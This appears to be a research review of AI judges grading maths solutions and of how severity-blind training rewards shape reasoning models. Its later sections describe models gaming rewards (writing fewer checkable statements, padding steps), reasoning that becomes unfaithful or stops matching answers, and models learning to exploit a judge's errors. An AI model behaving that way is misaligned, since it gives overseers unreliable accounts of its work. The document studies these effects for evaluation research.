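A second person marked 50 of the student answers under the same scheme. The two people gave the same mark on 82% of them and differed by one mark on the other nine, for an MSE of 0.18. The judges were clearly worse, even allowing for the small human sample. The best judge differed from the expert by two marks or more on 26.3% of the student answers.

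A few large marking errors strongly affect MSE. The published error rates imply that Gemini missed the expert's mark by five or more on five student answers. Mao and colleagues describe four cases of that size, in which Gemini over-marked by 9, 6, 5 and 5. These four make up about a quarter of its total squared error. About 75 of Gemini's roughly 139 wrong marks were off by one.

Mao and colleagues also sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two marks, attributing 26 to the severity of an error, 20 to logical rigour and 18 to missing steps or presentation. In one of the rigour cases, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, then left the first term out of a sum. Gemini identified both errors but deducted only 1 mark for the first and 3 for the second, giving 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5. As in the trigonometry script,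 Gemini found the errors but treated them as much less serious than the expert did.

These counts can't show how often Gemini was too generous, because the language model that did the first sorting was instructed to treat all three categories as cases where the human was strict and the judge lenient. Experts corrected the sorting afterwards. MSE also doesn't show whether a score was too high or too low.

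### Are human errors harder to predict?

Mao and colleagues suggest that judges do worse on student answers because human errors are less predictable to a language model. To test this, they gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the parts of answers that had lost marks, one step at a time. For each step, they recorded the highest probability the model had given to any next token (a word or part of a word) that actually appeared. The average was 0.33 for machine-written errors and 0.11 for student errors. Two other models gave similar results.

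This score favours longer steps, because they contain more tokens that could match. But student steps were also less predictable by perplexity, a standard measure that averages over every token. The difference in predictability therefore seems real, though several findings cast doubt on whether it causes the marking errors:

- DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same MSE on both sets. It did match the expert's mark exactly more often on machine-written answers, so the gap didn't disappear entirely.
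- In ProofBench, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each had their largest marking error on proofs by their own model. Gemini's error was 1.62 marks on its own proofs, compared with 1.23 on o3's and 1.18 on DeepSeek-R1's. A model's own writing should be unusually predictable to it. The proofs also differed in quality, so this comparison isn't clean.
- Rewriting student answers in a textbook style made their steps even less predictable, but Gemini's marking of 72 badly marked answers didn't get worse. On 8 of them, its error fell below two marks. This is weak evidence, because answers chosen for being badly marked will often do better on a second attempt by chance.

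Mao and colleagues compared only the averages for students and machines. A more direct test would take student answers to the same problem with the same human mark and check whether judges do worse on the less predictable ones.

The instructions could also explain this. The researchers told the models playing students to show clear steps and all necessary calculations. Real students leave steps out, and the experts deducted marks for that, but the judge had instructions to focus on "mathematical understanding rather than formatting". The judge and the experts would therefore disagree about missing steps more often when grading real students, however predictable the students' errors were.

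Changing the instructions didn't help in Mao and colleagues' experiments. Three alternative set-ups raised the share of student answers on which Gemini was off by at least two marks from 28.7% to between 31.2% and 34.8%. But two of the three kept the line about understanding, and one of those two also told Gemini to choose the most charitable reading of unclear work. Nobody tested a prompt that told the judge to stop giving credit at the first error.

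Showing the judges two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one poor, made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the judges only needed to learn the experts' standards, but the two examples gave little guidance on how to mark answers in between.

### Why one study finds leniency and another harshness

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that several AI judges were too lenient when grading university proofs. It compared AI and expert marks on AI-written proofs for 272 problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's marks were up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 too high. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

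Local grading conventions probably explain part of the difference. The experts in the school study required steps that Gemini treated as implied, while the teaching assistants accepted skipped steps that o3-mini did not. A judge that always applied the same standard for which steps a solution must show would look lenient compared with the first group and harsh compared with the second.

Instructions also affect how harshly AI judges grade. The stricter policy that Sapkota and Murshed tested made their judges too harsh. The instructions in the school study favoured generous grading, while those in the proof course did not.

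Whether a judge seems lenient or strict also depends on the quality of the work, because any error in marking a worthless answer gives it too many marks, and any error in marking a perfect one gives it too few. Suppose a judge gives 2 marks plus half the human mark, on a scale from 0 to 7. It would give 1.5 marks too many to an answer worth 1 and 1 mark too few to an answer worth 6, so it would seem lenient when grading a weak class and strict when grading a strong one.

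Donaldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each judge's marks on GPT-4o's physics solutions from the human marks. The table shows the predicted marks for human marks of 0%, 50% and 100%.

| Judge | Human gives 0% | Human gives 50% | Human gives 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

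All four models mark perfect work accurately, so in a class of strong students it would be hard to detect that o1 gives weak students too many marks. The newer models did much better, but some of the improvement may come from the procedure, since o1 marked three solutions at once and the others marked one at a time.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no overall bias here, though it under-marked two questions by about 31 percentage points. It was also the least accurate judge of the school scripts, so a judge that does well in one setting still needs checking in another.

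The school and proof-course studies differ in the model, instructions, marking scheme, local conventions and possibly the quality of the work, so comparing them can't show how much each factor affects the judge's marks. To find out, researchers could have one judge mark the same scripts several times and change one factor at a time, such as whether the instructions list the steps students may skip. They would need to report over-marking and under-marking separately for each kind of error and each level of human mark. They would also need at least two human markers, because in a case like the 0.16 m slip, the human's mark may be the unusual one.

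## Checking a judge with errors you planted

If a judge gives solution B 2 marks out of 6, it may have deducted marks for the false rule or only for the short working. Planting an error in a correct solution helps to distinguish these explanations, because the original and the altered version differ in only one place.

### A test in four steps

1. Collect correct solutions of the kind the judge will mark, from as many problems as possible.
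2. Copy each solution and plant one error in the copy. Record the step, the kind of error and how many marks it should lose.
3. Have two people mark the solutions independently, with some unaltered ones mixed in. Don't tell them which solutions contain errors, and keep versions of the same solution well apart.
4. Run the judge several times on every version, in a fresh conversation each time, and compare its marks with the human marks.

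Step 2 needs care. Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution, so that a judge couldn't find the error by checking only the first or last step. They didn't change the later lines, so if those lines used the number, the solution now has a second flaw, an unexplained return to the right value. In a more realistic error, the wrong value carries through to the end, as A's 54 does.

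Someone should then check by hand that each copy contains only the intended error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports doing this for 42 flawed solutions. Participants also had to point to the error before choosing its type from a list, which separates finding an error from classifying it.

The marks recorded in step 2 are only a prediction, so the human marks are essential. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI judges marked copies of one project, and each copy had a different planted error. The unaltered project averaged 95%. Only one error lowered the mark substantially, a script that generated random numbers and passed them off as data from the US Geological Survey. A headline that contradicted the finding and a causal claim based only on an association each had little effect.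 That looks far too lenient, but without human marks for the same copies it's hard to say how far the marks should have fallen.

### Trojan-Bench

Trojan-Bench, by Ospanov and colleagues, is the best example of this kind of test so far. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, picked a target mark at random, and planted errors that should reduce the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts independently marked all 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final mark for each.

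The experts' independent marks had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.62 and a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. The table compares these figures with those of some of the 20 judges, where versions with and without extended reasoning count as separate judges. Each judge had the reference solution and marking scheme, and its mark is the average of 16 runs.

| Grader | QWK | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
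| Second expert | 0.76 | 0.62 | ±0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.69 | 1.25 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 1.23 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 1.44 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.55 | 1.54 | +1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 1.58 | +1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 3.10 | +3.06 |

None of the 20 models matched the experts on QWK or MAE, and 18 of them gave too many marks on average in single runs. These models are all at least several months old, so current ones may do better.

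Comparing QWK scores makes the best judges look closer to the experts than they are. The average squared difference between the experts' marks was 1.19, so each expert's own squared error averaged about 0.6 if their errors were unrelated and equally large. Gemini 2.5 Flash's marks had an average squared difference of 3.1 from the agreed marks. Even if the agreed marks were as noisy as one expert's, the judge's own squared error would average about 2.5, more than four times an expert's.

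The human QWK also looks too low. When two graders have the same average and spread their marks equally widely, QWK equals their correlation, which was 0.89 here. Given the published figures, a QWK of 0.76 would require one expert's marks to be spread nearly twice as widely as the other's. MAE is therefore the safer baseline.

### What six problems can show

Six problems are enough to show that a judge can accept a badly flawed proof, and the overall gap between judges and experts is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But six problems are too few to rank judges with similar scores or to compare how well a judge grades geometry and algebra.

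Solutions to the same problem share a reference solution and a marking scheme, so a judge that misinterprets the scheme may misgrade all of them. If the judge's errors on two solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, then 48 solutions, with eight per problem, carry about as much information as 48 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 20 independent ones. The problems and their solutions have been public since 2025, so some judges may have been trained on them.

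Trojan-Bench provides even less information about particular kinds of error. Ospanov and colleagues list 71 planted errors, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors and only 8 computational slips. Many of the flawed solutions must contain more than one error, so their marks can't show the effect of each one.

Planted errors can also mislead a judge in a way that natural ones might not. On ProofBench, a marking scheme helped every judge, but on Trojan-Bench, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5 made smaller grading errors without the scheme and reference solution. For one proof worth 0, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 0.69 without these aids and 7 every time with them. It called the proof's construction fundamentally misunderstood when it graded without the scheme, but viable when it had the scheme. Ospanov and colleagues think small models match the proof's outline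 to the scheme without checking the argument. A proof made by editing the reference solution keeps most of that solution's outline, so this test probably overstates the problem for ordinary proofs.

### Planting errors automatically

To produce more examples, Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant the errors. The model receives a target mark for each checkpoint and writes a flawed proof to match. It then grades the proof under a separate prompt and revises it if the marks don't match the targets. This repeats for up to five rounds, stopping once the proof passes twice in a row. The process produced 200 solutions from four competitions.

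In an audit of 50 of them, experts' marks differed from the targets by 0.77 on average and from each other by 0.49. The experts never differed from each other by more than one mark, but about 17% of the targets were more than one mark off. The targets therefore seem too unreliable to use as the only standard for accepting a judge.

Planted errors may still be good enough for training a judge. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the synthetic solutions, its QWK on ProofBench rose from 0.70 to 0.79, and its bias fell from +1.11 to +0.15. ProofBench contains natural errors in other problems, so the planted errors must have something in common with real ones.

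### How MABGrader chooses a mark

The most common fault on Trojan-Bench was consistently marking too generously, and running the judge again does little to correct that. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark in all 16 runs on 38 of the 48 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues instead offer MABGrader, which makes the judge argue for every possible mark before choosing one.

For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the best case it can. The same model, with a different prompt, then rates how fair each case is on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. The system has 16 ratings to spend. It rates every case once, then uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options, to decide which case to rate again. At round t it picks the mark g with the highest value of

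average rating of g + 0.25 √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has already rated g. The second term favours marks it has rated less often. Suppose that by round 12 the case for 5 marks has ratings of 1, 1 and 0.75, and the case for 6 marks has a single rating of 0.75. Their values are 0.92 + 0.32 = 1.24 and 0.75 + 0.56 = 1.31, so it rates the case for 6 next.

With Gemini 3 Pro, MABGrader reduced the bias from +1.38 under majority voting to +0.34, and the MAE from 1.68 to 1.28. That MAE is still twice the gap between the experts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MABGrader was no better than the best majority vote. The researchers chose the 0.25 by testing several values on the same 48 solutions, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

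Most of the gain seems to come from arguing for every mark. With Qwen3.5-27B, MABGrader raised QWK from 0.30 to 0.57, but rating every case five times without its bandit algorithm gave 0.56. The algorithm mainly saves computation by using 16 ratings instead of 40.

Some of the improvement may also come from breaking ties in favor of the lower mark. In one example, the model gave its highest rating to the arguments for both 5 and 7, and the system chose 5, which was the human mark. (Elsewhere, the paper describes a random choice between tied marks.) Choosing the lower mark helps when the judge is too generous but would make a strict judge less accurate.

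### Paired tests

Paired tests compare a judge's marks on two versions of a solution. They are most useful when the expected result is clear in advance.

| Change | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a slip with a conceptual error at the same step | The mark falls | The judge ignores severity or relies on the final answer |
| Change only the final answer | Marks for earlier steps stay the same | The judge works backwards from the answer |
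| Reword the solution without changing its content | Nothing changes | The judge marks style |
| Add an abandoned attempt before the final proof | The final proof's mark stays the same | The judge counts work the solver discarded |

Solutions A and B need a small adjustment before they can serve as the first test, because A's error comes much later than B's. The adjusted versions both start from the correct solution and put the error in the line that combines the logarithms. In the first version, the solver miscopies 3x − 4 as 2x − 4. The equation becomes x(2x − 4) = 4, with roots of about 2.73 and −0.73, and the solver rejects the negative one. Under the six-mark scheme, this version loses only the accuracy mark and gets 5, as A does. The second version has B's false rule instead of the miscopying, and its mark should fall to 1 or 2.

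This pair is a demanding test because the solution with the more serious error reaches the right answer. The solution with the false rule ends with 2, which is right, and the one with the slip ends with 2.73, which is wrong. A judge that relies on the final answer will give the solution with the false rule a higher mark than the other, when it should give it a lower one.

The second test changes only the last line of B, from x = 2 to x = 3. B should still get about 1 or 2 marks. If the judge's mark drops from 4 to 1, the judge had been giving B credit for the answer. The same change to D should not affect its 5 marks, since the scheme gives marks for the roots and the rejection but none for the last line. Under a scheme with a separate answer mark, the change should remove only that mark.

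A judge may fail the first test because it missed the conceptual error or because it found the error but underrated its severity. These faults need different fixes, so testers should record both the judge's mark and whether it found the error.

How easily a judge finds an error also depends on the task. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems with images but kept the final answers correct. The judge saw each flawed solution beside the clean one and had to pick the better one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning chose correctly 97% of the time when the error was a logical fallacy and 82% when it was an incidental mistake, such as a copying error. Gull and colleagues' judges showed roughly the opposite pattern, catching most planted arithmetic errors and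 missing most misstated rules. As in ordinary marking, those judges had no clean copy for comparison.

### Checking the reasons

A judge can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 AI-written proofs in university mathematics. The experts recorded the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix.

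One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It has a recoverable error in step 5, where two sign conventions clash. The fatal error is in step 9, where the proof treats the only candidate for a minimum as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists. A judge that rejects the proof because of the sign clash reaches the right verdict but misses the fatal error.

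Kong and colleagues first scored the judges on their verdicts alone. Then another model compared each judge's reasons with the experts' notes, and accepted a criticism only if it identified the same step for essentially the same reason. When reasons counted, balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a judge's scores on valid and invalid proofs, fell by an average of 9.0 points across 11 judges.

| Judge | Valid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
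|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Scoring only the verdict therefore overstates how well these judges check proofs. But the 9.0-point drop isn't the share of verdicts with bad reasons. A judge that correctly rejects a proof scores 1 if it finds every relevant error, 0.75 if it finds the fatal one but misses something smaller, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal one. GPT-5.5's correct rejections averaged about 0.75. It may have nearly always found the fatal error and missed smaller ones, or it may have missed the fatal error in half of them and found every relevant error in the rest.

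The verdict score also doesn't account for severity. A proof with only a recoverable error counts as invalid, so a judge that misses a notation slip loses as many points as one that misses a broken argument.

Planted errors make the judge's reasons easier to check because the tester already knows what is wrong. A reason should count only if the judge identifies the step with the planted error and explains why it fails. The tester should separately count solutions that got the right mark for the wrong reason, since the judge may not mark the next one correctly.

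### A larger test with natural errors

Planted errors are tidier than the ones solvers make, so a judge also needs testing on ordinary work. IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues, has 1,000 human-graded, AI-written proofs for olympiad problems, split roughly equally among four grades. The judge sees only the problem and the proof.

| Judge | Correct grade | MAE, % of full marks | MAE out of 7 |
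|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% | 1.44 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% | 1.29 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% | 2.11 |

Random guessing would give the correct grade about 25% of the time. Gemini Deep Think had a lower MAE than o3 despite choosing fewer correct grades, so its mistakes were smaller on average. A perfect judge would still have an MAE of 3.9%, or 0.27 marks, because the four grades (7, 6, 1 and 0) can't match every human mark. All five judges date from 2025.

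These results are much weaker than the correlations Luong and colleagues report for their proof grader, which were 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. That grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines. The correlations also compare models' average scores over 30 problems, so many of the grader's errors on individual proofs cancelled out. Because of this averaging, a judge can rank models well but still be too unreliable to mark one student's exam.

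### When to accept a judge

Ospanov and colleagues mention a QWK of at least 0.70 as a common standard for automated scoring. The gap between human markers on the same scripts is a safer standard, because QWK depends heavily on the mix of marks.

The comparison should also be made separately for each level of severity. Suppose two people differ by an average of 0.9 marks on every kind of error, and a judge differs from them by an average of 0.5 marks on 80 scripts with slips and 2.5 marks on 20 scripts with conceptual errors. The judge's overall MAE is (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.9, the same as the gap between the two people, but its MAE on conceptual errors is nearly three times that gap.

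The following criteria for a seven-mark problem are a reasonable starting point. The margins are a matter of judgement and should be tighter if the marks decide who passes. The first three criteria apply separately to each type of solution: correct solutions, harmless slips, slips that change the answer, omissions, conceptual errors with a right answer, and conceptual errors with a wrong answer.

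- The judge's MAE from each person is no more than 0.25 marks above the MAE between the two people.
- Its average bias is within 0.5 marks of zero.
- It misses a person's mark by three or more no more often than the other person does.
- It lowers the mark when a conceptual error replaces a slip at least as often as people do.
- It names the planted error and explains it correctly at least as often as people do.
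- Rewording a solution or adding an abandoned attempt changes the average mark by less than 0.5.

A small test can make a bad judge look acceptable, so the 95% confidence intervals for bias and for the effect of rewording should lie entirely inside the margins. If the gaps between judge and human marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, an interval of ±0.5 requires about 35 scripts in each group, even if the judge has no bias. The eight slips in Trojan-Bench would give an interval of about ±1.

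A judge that fails only on conceptual errors could still mark the other scripts if it reliably sent suspected conceptual errors to a person, but it would have to detect those errors first. Whoever runs the test should set aside some solutions with planted errors, avoid looking at them while adjusting the instructions, and retest the judge with them whenever the model, the instructions or the marking scheme changes.

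## What a reward that ignores severity teaches a model

A severity-blind reward is a training reward that treats minor and serious errors alike. The most common kind is the outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is still a standard way to train reasoning models, according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026).

### From marks to updates

Many developers train models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works in four steps:

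1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. Xie and colleagues use eight.
2. A program or an AI judge gives each solution a reward, r.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward, μ, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. The result, (r − μ) / σ, is the solution's advantage.
4. The update makes every token in a solution with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a solution with a negative advantage less likely.

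Suppose solutions A to D form one group. An outcome-only reward gives them 0, 1, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. The update makes B's false rule for adding logarithms more likely. It also makes A's correct use of the law less likely, because A later added 16 and 48 wrongly. Ye, Yu and colleagues call right answers like B's "spurious successes" in *Beyond Correctness* (2025).

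If any error means failure, all four solutions get 0. Each score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the four attempts. If the group also includes a flawless fifth solution, that solution's advantage is +2 and the others get −0.5 each. The update then discourages D's harmless sign slip as strongly as B's false rule.

The six-mark scheme gives 5, 1, 5 and 5 if B gets the lower of its two possible marks. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73, so the advantages are about +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. The update now discourages B and encourages the other three. C is encouraged despite reporting a false root because an advantage only compares a solution with the rest of its group.

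The size of B's penalty makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap when the other three marks are equal. If B had 4 marks instead of 1, the advantages would be the same. The size does matter once the group contains three or more different marks. If a flawless fifth solution gets 6 marks, A's advantage is +0.34 when B gets 1 mark and zero when B gets 4. A developer who raises the penalty for a false rule from 5 points to 25 may therefore change the updates much less than expected.

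### Four ways to ignore severity

A reward can ignore severity by checking only the answer, by failing any work that contains an error, or by deducting the same amount for every error. With equal deductions, A, B, C and D would all get the same reward and an advantage of zero, because each has one error.

A reward can also depend on where the first error occurs. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, used this approach to train small models on physics problems. If the first error is in step e of a solution with n steps, the reward is

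r = e / (n + 1),

and a flawless solution gets 1. The formula takes more off for early errors, as Maxwell's teachers did, but Jaiswal and colleagues apply it "regardless of error type".

To compare this reward with the others, we can divide the logarithm solution into six steps: combine the logarithms, remove the logarithm, form the quadratic, apply the formula, find the roots and reject the bad one. A goes wrong in step 4 and gets 4/7, D in step 5 and gets 5/7, and C in step 6 and gets 6/7. B's solution has only three steps and goes wrong in the first, so B gets 1/4. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate from each reward, although Jaiswal and colleagues used a different update rule.

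| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Any error fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same cost for every error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position of the first error | −0.12 | −1.55 | +1.15 | +0.52 |
| Six-mark scheme | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

The position reward ranks B last only because B's false rule comes in the first line. A solver who miscopied 3x − 4 as 2x − 4 in that line and did everything else correctly would get 1/7, less than B gets. A solver who used a false rule in the last of six lines would get 6/7.

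The same problem affects the labels that researchers use for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used criterion based on the first error. A grader labels the first step, then the first two steps together, and so on, giving 0 if the steps so far contain no error and 1 if they do. A's labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Every label after the first error has to be 1, so the sequence shows only where the solution first went wrong. A miscopied number gets the same labels as a false rule would at the same step.

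Stopping at the first error simplifies grading because graders don't have to decide how much follow-through credit the later steps deserve, but it discards the information needed to judge severity.

Jia and colleagues train their process reward model without any step labels. They assume that a solution contains an error exactly when its final answer is wrong. B's solution therefore counts as flawless, so a model that scores individual steps can still learn to accept a lucky correct answer.

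### How many steps get the wrong signal

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it penalizes a good step in a failed solution as much as the bad ones. In Xie and colleagues' sample, 49.9% of the steps behind wrong answers were right (1,622 of 3,252), and 18.2% of the steps behind correct answers were wrong (350 of 1,928). Across both groups, an outcome-only reward would penalize a right step or reward a wrong one 38% of the time.

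The count doesn't measure severity. The AI judge had to mark a step incorrect if it contained any error, so the 350 wrong steps could be mostly false rules like B's or mostly harmless slips like D's. The judge also had to assume that earlier steps were correct, so many of the 1,622 right steps may use wrong values from earlier lines. It found no wrong step in 18 of the solutions with wrong answers, so it probably missed some errors.

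The two percentages also do different amounts of harm. A's use of the law of logarithms is penalised in one group but rewarded in every group where solvers use the law and then add correctly. Over many solutions, good steps that lead to right answers should be rewarded more than they are penalised, so penalising them occasionally probably just slows training. A wrong step that helps to produce the right answer is a bigger problem, because more training makes it more common.

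### What models should learn from each reward

The table lists habits that each reward should encourage if a model simply learns whatever scores best.

| Reward | Habit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | settles on an answer and justifies it afterwards | observed on some tasks |
| Answer only | writes vaguer steps | observed on some tasks |
| Any error fails | makes fewer statements that a judge can check | prediction |
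| Same cost for every error | removes slips before misconceptions | prediction with indirect support |
| Share of steps that are right | writes extra steps | observed in one small model |
| Position of the first error | puts many easy steps before the hard one and few after it | prediction |

When any error the judge catches fails the whole solution, a model can raise its reward by writing less, unless the judge also counts gaps as errors. If each statement has a 2% chance of containing such an error, a solution with 10 statements passes 82% of the time and one with 30 passes 55%.

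Even so, a strict reward can work better than checking only the answer. In a preliminary experiment in *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated correct answers with flawed reasoning as wrong. Compared with a model trained on answers alone, theirs improved more slowly at first but ended with clearly better scores on the 2024 AIME.

When every error lowers the reward equally, a model gains as much by fixing a slip as by fixing a misconception. Slips should usually be easier to fix, so they should disappear first. The position reward has the same weakness, and a model can also raise it without correcting any error. A could raise its reward from 4/7 to 4/5 by stopping right after the wrong sum, or to 7/10 by splitting its first three steps into six.

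Jaiswal and colleagues' results are consistent with slips disappearing before conceptual errors. They trained four models of 1 billion to 3.8 billion parameters and compared their wrong answers on 370 physics problems with those from ordinary prompting. The share of wrong answers with calculation errors fell sharply for three models, including a drop from 52.1% to 31.4% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The share with conceptual errors stayed above 42% for all four models and rose for two.

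Part of that rise comes from having fewer wrong answers overall. For Phi 3.5 Mini, the conceptual share rose from 50.8% to 56.7% of wrong answers, but fell from roughly 34% to 27% of all problems. For Qwen it rose on both measures, from roughly 27% to 33% of all problems. The reward may not be the cause, because the models also received feedback during training that depended on the type of error. Feedback on a calculation error included the result of running code, while feedback on a conceptual error included formulas that the model still had to apply correctly. Jaiswal and colleagues also trained each model only once.

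### A comparison on a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared several rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, so every unmatched step counted equally. It also penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

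| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions | Average difference in length from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |

The steps-only model got the most answers right but had the least valid reasoning. (The paper's abstract says the steps-only model's steps were more valid than the outcome-only model's, but the published figures contradict this.) The steps-only model's solutions were often too long and sometimes repeated steps. On the 45 questions, a smaller share of its steps matched the reference than of the outcome-only model's steps, even though it had been trained to produce matching steps.

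The validity figures for the first two models correspond to 18 and 10 valid solutions, so chance could explain much of that difference. The accuracy gap of 10 percentage points is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but each reward had only one training run. A model trained with 10% weight on steps and 90% on the outcome scored 49.3%, below the model trained on the outcome alone, so results may vary by several points between runs. The step reward also used the intermediate results in the reference solutions, while the outcome reward used only the final answers, so the extra information may explain the gain in accuracy. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence of how current models would respond.

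### Why valid reasoning may still be unfaithful

A judge that reads only the text can't tell whether the reasoning is faithful, so training can improve the written argument without making the model rely on it.

A reward can still encourage faithful reasoning indirectly when the model needs the steps to find the answer. If it can answer just as well without them, the reward gives it no incentive to use them.

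Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide the best direct evidence on this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematical task, and measured two things before and after training:

- Causal importance is how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short and make it answer immediately. They average the change over every possible cut.
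- Sufficiency is how often another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together. The researchers first delete the answer from the reasoning.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. These results show that outcome-only training often fails to make reasoning more faithful, but not that it generally makes reasoning less faithful, since each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended close to zero, so the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason.

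Some of the reasoning also became vague. On a task that required several changes to a grid of numbers, the model got more answers right, but its steps shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On geometry problems, however, it learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, and both measures rose.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, while reasoning was 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. These results fit the idea that models learn to use written steps when the steps help.

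The model's behavior before training also mattered. Tasks with high sufficiency before training tended to have high sufficiency afterwards (correlation 0.62). On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 worked examples from a stronger model before the outcome-only training were enough to raise both substantially.

Causal importance is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a model also scores low if it finishes its working early and keeps writing. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls this extra text "reasoning theater". The early steps may be faithful even though the later ones don't affect the answer.

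Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, added hints to questions and tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning when a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that this second model flagged, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it did not flag. Training rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

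When Xiong and colleagues trained two small models only on mathematics, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then fell 0.04 below that peak. When they trained on a mixture of subjects that included instruction-following tasks, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early gains are probably slightly overstated because they are measured at the best point in each run. Xiong and colleagues linked the improvement to more predictable responses and more attention to the question, and found no sign that the models relied more on their reasoning.

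Other studies found that a model's reasoning can stop matching its answers. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome-only training on questions with images raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the share of solutions whose reasoning didn't match the answer rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140. *CLARity* (2025) describes a similar decline in consistency on multiple-choice legal questions, where lucky answers are common. If the reasoning points to one answer and the model gives another, the reasoning is invalid and probably didn't produce the answer.

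None of these experiments compared a severity-blind reward with a severity-weighted one, so they can't show whether severity weighting would have made the reasoning more faithful.

### The case for checking only the answer

Outcome-only rewards take little compute because a simple program can compare an answer with the known one, whereas Xie and colleagues' method needs an AI judge to read every solution during training. Ding and colleagues explain that many developers prefer a program because it is also harder to fool than a judge. A model that trains against a judge for long enough may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, including the kinds of over-marking described earlier.

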